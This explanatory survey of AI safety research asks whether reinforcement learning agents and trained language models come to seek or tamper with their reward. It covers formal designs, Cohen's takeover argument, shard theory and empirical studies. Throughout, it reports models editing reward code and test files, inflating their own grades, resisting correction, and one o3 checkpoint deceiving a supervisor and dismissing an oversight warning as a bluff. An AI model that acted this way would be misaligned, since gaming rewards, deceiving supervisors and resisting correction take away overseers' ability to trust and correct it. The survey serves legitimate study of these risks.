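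They also ran a toy experiment with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions. The reward maximizer always chose a state where a jammed sensor reported 3, the highest reward. The restricted agent could usually choose only among states with accurate sensors. However, it had first worked out the candidates' probabilities from two states that the experimenters knew had accurate sensors, and outside a toy experiment somebody would have to guarantee such states. The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. The designers must also exclude utility functions that favour delusion directly, such as one that gives the highest score to a jammed sensor, because the restriction would not stop the agent from pursuing such a goal.

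Everitt and Hutter leave open whether their agent avoids three problems that Nate Soares raised in *The Value Learning Problem* (2015). These are ontology identification, corrigibility (letting people correct or shut down the system), and unforeseen inductions (where the agent generalizes from its evidence in a way nobody intended).

### Which tampering does each design prevent?

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* separates two things an agent might corrupt. One is the reward function, the program that turns information into a number. The other is the information that the program receives. In the grid of rocks and diamonds,

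reward = D × (diamonds in the goal area) + K × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want D = 1 and K = −1, but the initial settings reward rocks. The agent can flip each setting by stepping on a tile. An ordinary reward maximizer sets both to 1 and collects everything.

A current-reward-function agent scores all future states with the settings in place when it chooses, so it can't raise its score by changing them. As discussed earlier for this grid, how it responds to correction depends on whether it foresees how a change would affect its later behaviour. The table compares both versions with the alternatives.

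| What the agent maximizes | What it has no reason to do | Result in the grid | Openness to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward as it arrives | – | Sets D and K to 1, gathers everything | Welcomes only corrections that raise its reward |
| Score under its current function, foreseeing changes | Replace the function | Avoids the user, gathers rocks | Resists |
| Score under its current function, planning as if it will never change | Replace the function or protect it | Passes the user, gathers diamonds | Doesn't resist, but doesn't seek correction |
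| Score under the function the user intends, learned from the user | Falsify the user's answers | Visits the user, gathers diamonds | Ignores corrections it judges uninformative |
| Score under the function the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy | Influence the user | Predicts the correction, gathers diamonds | Ignores corrections the user would not have made in that case |
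| Score computed from its beliefs about the world | Falsify its inputs | Gathers real diamonds | Depends on which design above it is combined with |

The agent that plans as if its function will never change looks best here partly because the user stands on its shortest route. It would not have gone looking for a user who stood elsewhere. It can also waste effort by pushing rocks into the goal area and then clearing them out after the correction. The two designs that learn from the user can plan for a correction, but an agent seeking information may use unpleasant means to get it, such as forceful interrogation.

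These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own choices. This assumption could fail if people or other machines can inspect the function, because the agent might then change the function to persuade them that it will cooperate.

Current-reward-function agents can still falsify their inputs, for example by taping pictures of diamonds over their view. Hibbard's remedy, in the last row of the table, is to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs. An agent that has seen the real diamonds can keep track of them in its model after the pictures cover its view.

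The reward function must then be able to interpret those beliefs. A model that is 90 per cent confident the world is in state 1, not state 2, might record this as (0.9, 0.1), and after retraining it might record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A function written for the old format would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist any retraining of its model, even if it would make the model more accurate. An agent that plans as if its model will never change has no such reason, but somebody still has to update the function whenever the format changes, which is a small-scale version of the ontology identification problem.

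### The magic box

Several of these designs let the agent learn its goal from signals that people send. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that such an agent can never separate the message from what it refers to. If people send a large reward because they like the state of the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that".

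The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a short account of the argument, starts with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. This removes the usual worry that people might reward the wrong thing. A camera points at the box and passes the number to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen: reward equals the number on the box, or reward equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting paper showing a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the paper, so it discards the first hypothesis. From then on it tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera, using all the energy it can obtain to guard the camera against accidents and people.

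Interviewed for Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen set out the six assumptions behind this conclusion:

- The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
- It does not start out regarding the box hypothesis as far more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
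- Testing the hypotheses costs it little.
- Its range of actions is rich enough that some course of action would give it control of its reward against all opposition.
- A sufficiently advanced agent beats a less capable opponent in any contest it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead to wireheading, and the last two make it catastrophic. Cohen gives chess as a case where the third assumption fails. The hypothesis "I am rewarded for winning" is much simpler than one about a computer on Earth that evaluates chess games, so a chess program would never test the more complex hypothesis.

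The longer the agent's plans, the less plausible the camera hypothesis has to be for testing it to be worthwhile. Suppose the agent receives 0.6 per step for doing its task and 1 per step if it controls what the camera sees, and that it gives up one step's reward to run a test. If p is the probability of the camera hypothesis and n is the number of steps left after the test, testing is worthwhile when p × 0.4 × n > 0.6. With five steps left, p must exceed 30 per cent. With a million steps left, a probability of about two in a million is enough.

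Designers might try to teach the agent that the paper doesn't count by pressing a button to cancel the reward whenever something blocks the box. Cohen replies that the agent could still believe a slightly amended camera hypothesis, in which reward is what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button. He allows that enough such amendments might make the hypothesis too complicated for the agent to take seriously, and would like people to study this. He is less optimistic about using other advanced agents as guards, because the first agent could offer to secure their rewards as well as its own.

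The argument applies differently to Everitt and Hutter's agent, which treats reward as possibly corrupted evidence. After the experiment with the paper, it can conclude that it blocked the camera and that people still care about the number on the box. But it can't rule out that they care about the reward itself, so its behaviour depends on how much weight the designers gave that possibility at the start. Hibbard's agent avoids this ambiguity because its designers fix the goal in advance, but they then need a description that identifies the right things in a model nobody has seen.

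Cohen and colleagues discuss five remedies, and have concerns about all of them:

- **Myopia** means planning only a few steps ahead, so that the test takes up too much of the time the agent cares about. Such agents already exist, but they can't pursue long-term goals.
- **Imitation learning** trains a system to do what a person would do. It gives up the search for better methods, which is the main attraction of reinforcement learning.
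- **Quantilization** has the agent choose at random among fairly good actions instead of taking the very best one. This makes an extreme plan unlikely without ruling it out.
- **Risk aversion** makes the agent avoid actions that could turn out badly. Cohen has designed an agent that does not explore in the way his second assumption requires, and he thinks it could be safe for that reason.
- **Inverse reinforcement learning** infers people's goals from their behaviour. Everitt and Hutter warn that in its simplest form the agent can still falsify what it sees, so that the evidence favours a goal that is easy to satisfy.

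### AIXI with any utility function

Wyeth and Hutter cite this argument as a reason to extend AIXI beyond reward. They let the agent maximize any continuous utility function of its interaction history. Roughly, a utility function is continuous if a long enough opening stretch of a history nearly determines its utility. They prove that an optimal policy exists for continuous utility functions. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Suppose the agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. The agent should press it at some point, but waiting one more step is always better.

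Wyeth and Hutter also show that an agent's preference can depend on what it assumes when one of its hypotheses stops making predictions. In one example, a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky action gives 2, but each risky action has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^(−t). If the agent treats the end as death, with no further reward, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3 and always taking the safe one is worth 1. In their alternative, the agent treats the end as ignorance about what follows and assumes the worst continuation that the rules allow. No reward in this example is below 1, so that continuation still gives 1 at every step. Always taking the risky action is then worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it. They don't claim that such pessimism is the right response to ignorance.

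The extended agent still assigns utility to sequences of actions and observations. Hibbard's u(h) is also a function of the history, so designers could give it to this agent if u(h) is continuous. But the theorems take the utility function as given and don't show how to write it. Writing one for a diamond maximizer would be even harder than in Hibbard's version, because AIXI doesn't settle on a single model. The function would have to identify the diamonds in every program that still fits the agent's history, however each program represents the world.

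## Do systems trained by reinforcement learning come to want reward?

AIXI pursues reward by definition. The AI systems that companies actually train are neural networks, and rewarding a network during training doesn't by itself make it pursue reward. In a typical method, the network serves as the policy, the rule that turns what the agent has observed into actions. After an action, a separate training program adjusts the network:

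change to the policy = step size × (reward − usual reward) × (the change that makes the action just taken more likely)

If mopping earns the cleaning robot a reward of 1 when it usually earns 0.4, the training program makes mopping more likely in similar situations. If mopping earns 0, the program makes it less likely. AIXI predicts and compares future rewards whenever it acts. In the robot's case, only the training program's calculation uses the reward, and the policy network may never receive, predict or represent it. The goals the network ends up pursuing depend on how these adjustments change the network.

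### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed one account of this in 2022, originally to explain human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. In time the person acquires a "shard", an influence on decisions that is active in certain situations, here around friends. On this view the person comes to value friendship rather than the reward signal it triggered.

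*Shard Theory*, an overview of the research program, also applies the idea to artificial learners, aiming to explain how a schedule of rewards shapes what a learner values. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* objects that the theory's account of people leaves out top-down influences on learning, which may make human values less tied to particular situations than the theory implies.

### Turner's case against reward as a goal

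In a 2022 essay, Turner argued from this that reward is not what trained AI agents optimize. He called an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. He expected that the kind of training shown above would not usually produce such an agent.

In Turner's main example, a person trains an agent by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever thoughts were guiding the agent at the time, which were probably about trash. Later the agent learns that the button changes its behaviour. Turner asks why it would then seize the button. Nothing has ever strengthened thoughts about the button, so the agent's only motive for pressing it would be to turn itself into something that presses buttons.

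An agent that cares about trash has a reason not to press its reward button. It can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press again and neglect the trash, and it judges that future by what it cares about now, as Dewey's agent does when it considers rewriting its goal. Pope added that such an agent might still want control of the button to stop people from changing its values. Taking control for that reason would also endanger people, but it would not be wireheading.

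Reinforcement learning theory contains proofs that some algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward. Value iteration, for instance, keeps a table of values for every state and repeatedly updates each entry from the rewards and values of the states next to it. If a drug on the far side of the world is rewarding enough, its value spreads back through the table until the policy is to go and get it. Turner replies that the conditions for these proofs don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action once would soon destroy itself. If an agent has never pressed its reward button, it has received no update towards pressing it.

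Another argument is that training selects policies for high reward, so it must select for wanting reward. Turner answers that it selects equally for wanting whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking the goal or red objects as much as seeking reward. Evolution similarly selected people for genetic fitness, but people did not come to maximize it.

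Turner concedes that AIXI would kill people and then wirehead forever, unless its reward function were something like a constant, but he denies that AIXI is the limit that real training approaches. He accepts that some people care about reward for its own sake, and expects intelligent trained agents to acquire weaker, secondary motives of this kind. His case depends on the order in which an agent learns. If it happens to press the reward button early, before it cares about much else, training will strengthen button-pressing, so he advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand what pressing it would do.

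### Could training produce a planner that seeks reward?

The writer gwern objects that a simple training rule can produce a network that itself works out how to get reward. His example is a machine with two arms, only one of which gives much reward. If that is the left arm, a network with no memory learns to pull it, and keeps pulling it after the arms are swapped until further training slowly undoes the habit. A network with memory, trained by the same rule and given the history of its rewards, fails a few times after a swap and then changes arms, even though training has stopped.

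Such a network has to approximate the following calculation. Suppose the good arm gives a reward four times in five and the bad arm once in five, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody has just swapped them. On the arm that had been good, a failure is four times as likely after a swap (0.8 against 0.2), so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by four. Five failures in a row raise those odds from 1 to 999 to 1,024 to 999, and changing arms becomes the better choice.

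This refutes any claim that such training can only produce habits. But the game has no task apart from collecting reward, so it can't show whether a network would give up a task to get reward. Turner agrees that a system optimizes reward if most of its power comes from an explicit search for actions that score well on reward, as AIXI's does.

Michael Cohen, whose argument about the magic box assumes an agent that investigates where its reward comes from, defended that assumption in an online discussion. He argued that an agent is deliberately optimizing reward, whatever its deepest motive, if it revises its idea of success according to the reward it observes and then pursues success. Likewise, predicting what would happen if Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House doesn't require knowing why he wanted to. Cohen's opponents replied that a video-game player may want a high score but not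 one that comes from cheating. Such a player can understand how the score is produced and still not tamper with it. The two sides disagree about whether an agent uses reward to learn what to want, or only to learn how to get something it already wants.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that an agent could decide to tamper with its reward long after training, even if it never had the chance before. Once it understood how computers and reinforcement learning work, it could see that every past success, whatever the task, ended with a high number in a certain memory location. An agent motivated by reward would be justified in concluding that writing to that location is all it needs to do. It would then have reason to hide this intention until it could prevent people from stopping it. They compare it to a bear cub that does tricks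 for fish, grows up and realizes that it can take the fish.

The analogy assumes that the network already wants reward, which is the point in dispute. A bear wants fish before anybody trains it, but a network doesn't want a number in memory unless training makes it want one. Bengio and colleagues do show that good behaviour throughout training can't rule out the reinterpretation, because the memory-location explanation fits every past reward as well as the intended explanation does.

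### Reward hacking and reward optimization

By 2025, AI models were often reward hacking, and people asked Turner whether this proved him wrong. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he argues that the term covers two behaviours. Specification gaming means scoring well by an unintended solution to the task, such as writing the tests' expected outputs into a program that should calculate them. Reward optimization means raising the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number. Turner regards almost everything observed so far as specification gaming, about which he made no prediction in his 2022 essay.

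It isn't always clear whether a model wants reward or only wants its work to score well. A reader of the essay gave the example of a model that, told to minimize a program's running time, overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Another replied that a timer, like a camera, is an input to the reward function, so altering it is tampering with the reward channel, but the model may have cared only about making the reading low. Other readers doubted that the distinction matters much for safety, since a model that will do anything to make its work score well is dangerous even if it never touches the stored reward.

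Turner has withdrawn one of his 2022 arguments. He had reasoned that reward could become an agent's main goal only early in training, when the agent would not yet know that reward existed. But language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He adds that a model may have absorbed the stereotype that clever AIs pursue reward, and may act it out. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it.

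He has also said what would refute this prediction. Somebody would have to publish a credible demonstration of a trained system that

- chooses more reward without the task over the task without more reward, more than 70 per cent of the time and across varied tasks;
- acquired this tendency from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or training on examples of doing so;
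- tries to influence the reward signal itself, and doesn't merely find unintended solutions.

A stricter version would also require evidence that the behaviour came from reinforcement learning and not from stories about misbehaving AI.

### Experiments with an open reward channel

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested tampering directly in 2024. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. Turner reports that the model edited this code 8 times in 33,000 trials, but the paper's count is 45 in 32,768, or about one in 730. Turner takes the rarity as support for his prediction, while Bengio and colleagues take the same experiment as evidence that advanced models are capable of weak forms of tampering. Both readings are fair because the model was able to tamper but almost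 never did so.

In that experiment the model had to go out of its way to tamper. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, made tampering as easy as writing a number. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles. Training ran for 500 rounds under each of three arrangements:

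- In the control arrangement, an external score of the answer determined the reward.
- In the "honest" arrangement, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward.
- In the "selfgrade" arrangement, the model's grade was the reward.

On summaries, the self-grading Llama model soon gave itself about 0.95 out of 1, while its external score stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for the control model. The gap between its grade and its external score reached about 0.92, but the gap was about 0.55 even in the honest arrangement, so some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the self-grading models inflated their grades by only about 0.20. Mistral learned to do arithmetic fairly well, scoring 0.75, but still inflated its grades.

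Africa and Ting also prove that if one action always yields the maximum reward of 1, and honest actions average at most r, an optimal policy always takes the first, because each honest action earns at least 1 − r less on average. The experiment shows that ordinary models find such an action quickly, but it doesn't show that they wanted reward. The training rule strengthens whatever the model did before a high reward, and here a high reward always followed writing a high grade, so a habit of writing high grades explains the result just as well.

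*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports similar results from four environments with planted loopholes, including a score field that the model could alter. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes. In some cases their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved, so a developer who watched only performance would have missed the exploitation. The exploits carried over to other settings only to a limited extent, which suggests that the models had learned something narrower than a general desire for reward.

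### Does behaviour follow beliefs about the grader?

To distinguish a habit from a goal, an experimenter has to change what a model believes about reward and see whether its behaviour changes. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tries this with a prompt that contains an instruction about which kind of number to output and a hint that the opposite choice earns reward. A version from late in a training run of OpenAI's o3 model followed the hint more often than both an early version and the released o3. It even decoded a hint written in a programming language known for being unreadable. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned.

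Prompting is a poor way to change a model's beliefs, because a capable model may suspect a test and act on what it thinks the tester wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed beliefs through further training. They studied reward-seeking, which means basing behaviour on beliefs about what the grader (whatever scores the model's output) rewards, regardless of motive.

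They trained two copies of a model on invented news articles, memos, papers and the like. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader prefers lists built in a single line of code (a "comprehension") and the company's leadership prefers a longer loop. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Each copy read about 9,200 documents, half about each party, and the documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Then both copies wrote code:

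grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and the leadership wants loops) − (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants loops and the leadership wants them)

If the rates are 70 and 30 per cent, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the leadership would have a negative gap, and a model that ignores both parties would have a gap of zero. The test needs the second party. Højmark and colleagues had earlier tried documents about one party at a time, and a model trained to please the leadership also obeyed an invented European law because it inferred that the leadership would endorse the law.

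The comparisons across tasks use log-odds, which convert a rate p to ln(p/(1 − p)), so that a real effect still shows when a model already does something nearly all the time. In log-odds, the gap between 70 and 30 per cent is 1.69, and the gap between 99 and 95 per cent is 1.65, although the second pair differs by only 4 percentage points.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please users, graders or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly showed which party each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attribute this partly to weak training and partly to the original model's lean towards graders.

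### The rise over the o3 run

They then applied the method to four checkpoints (versions saved during training) from an o3 run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint they trained 36 copies, covering three coding habits and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and the invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one in every pairing that included the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

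The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on some others, including a set of realistic programming exercises. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later checkpoints had just learned the documents better or reasoned for longer, and found that neither explained the increase. However, these results all come from a single run of one family of models.

Coding style is harmless, so they repeated the test for honesty. In one task, the model gets the access it needs only if it promises a supervisor never to use a certain tool, but it can't finish the job without that tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise.

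| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise at a rate close to this 87 per cent, and it stopped when it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. In one example of its written reasoning, it recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, noted that the grader runs tests which would otherwise fail, and decided to deceive the supervisor. In a second task, which pressured the model to falsify a regulatory report, the gap was again much larger for the late checkpoint.

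These results are evidence against a strong version of Turner's view, in which a trained model's beliefs about reward hardly affect what it does. But they don't meet his test, because the checkpoints did what they thought the grader wanted and didn't tamper with the grader. Breaking the promise also completed the task, so they never had to choose between the task and the reward. It is also unclear how far the results apply to released models. The released o3 followed reward hints less often than the late checkpoint, but the discussion of the toy environment leaves open whether safety training removed the tendency or partly hid it.

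### Models trained to cheat, and the question of motive

Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on programming problems where passing the tests earned reward. Both had learned to edit the test files. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model, and 15 points for the one based on Kimi K2.5, compared with 2. These figures cover one habit, comprehensions, on short Python tasks. The gap also grew on most of the other tasks, though not for Kimi on the task with the promise.

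During training, these two models did interfere with part of the reward channel, the test files that determined their reward. The measurement gave them no reward channel to interfere with and recorded only whose coding preferences they followed. Since the documents never mentioned test files, the result suggests that learning to cheat on tests can make a model more responsive to graders in general.

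Evidence from inside newer models also supports this. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Suppressing the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation was helping it earn reward.

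These measurements don't show why a model follows the grader. It might value approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to avoid modification and protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues (2026) state in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, that their definition doesn't distinguish the two. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds other possibilities, such as a model that wants each individual action reinforced, or one that wants developers to deploy it and will give up reward for that.

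Redwood Research describes an "honest test" that might reveal a pure reward seeker. Developers would truthfully offer a model full control of its training inside a sealed environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The test would work only if the model believed the offer, and the late o3 checkpoint might not have believed it. When the toy environment's prompt warned the checkpoint that a person would review its reasoning if it disobeyed, it sometimes decided the warning was a bluff and followed the reward hint anyway.
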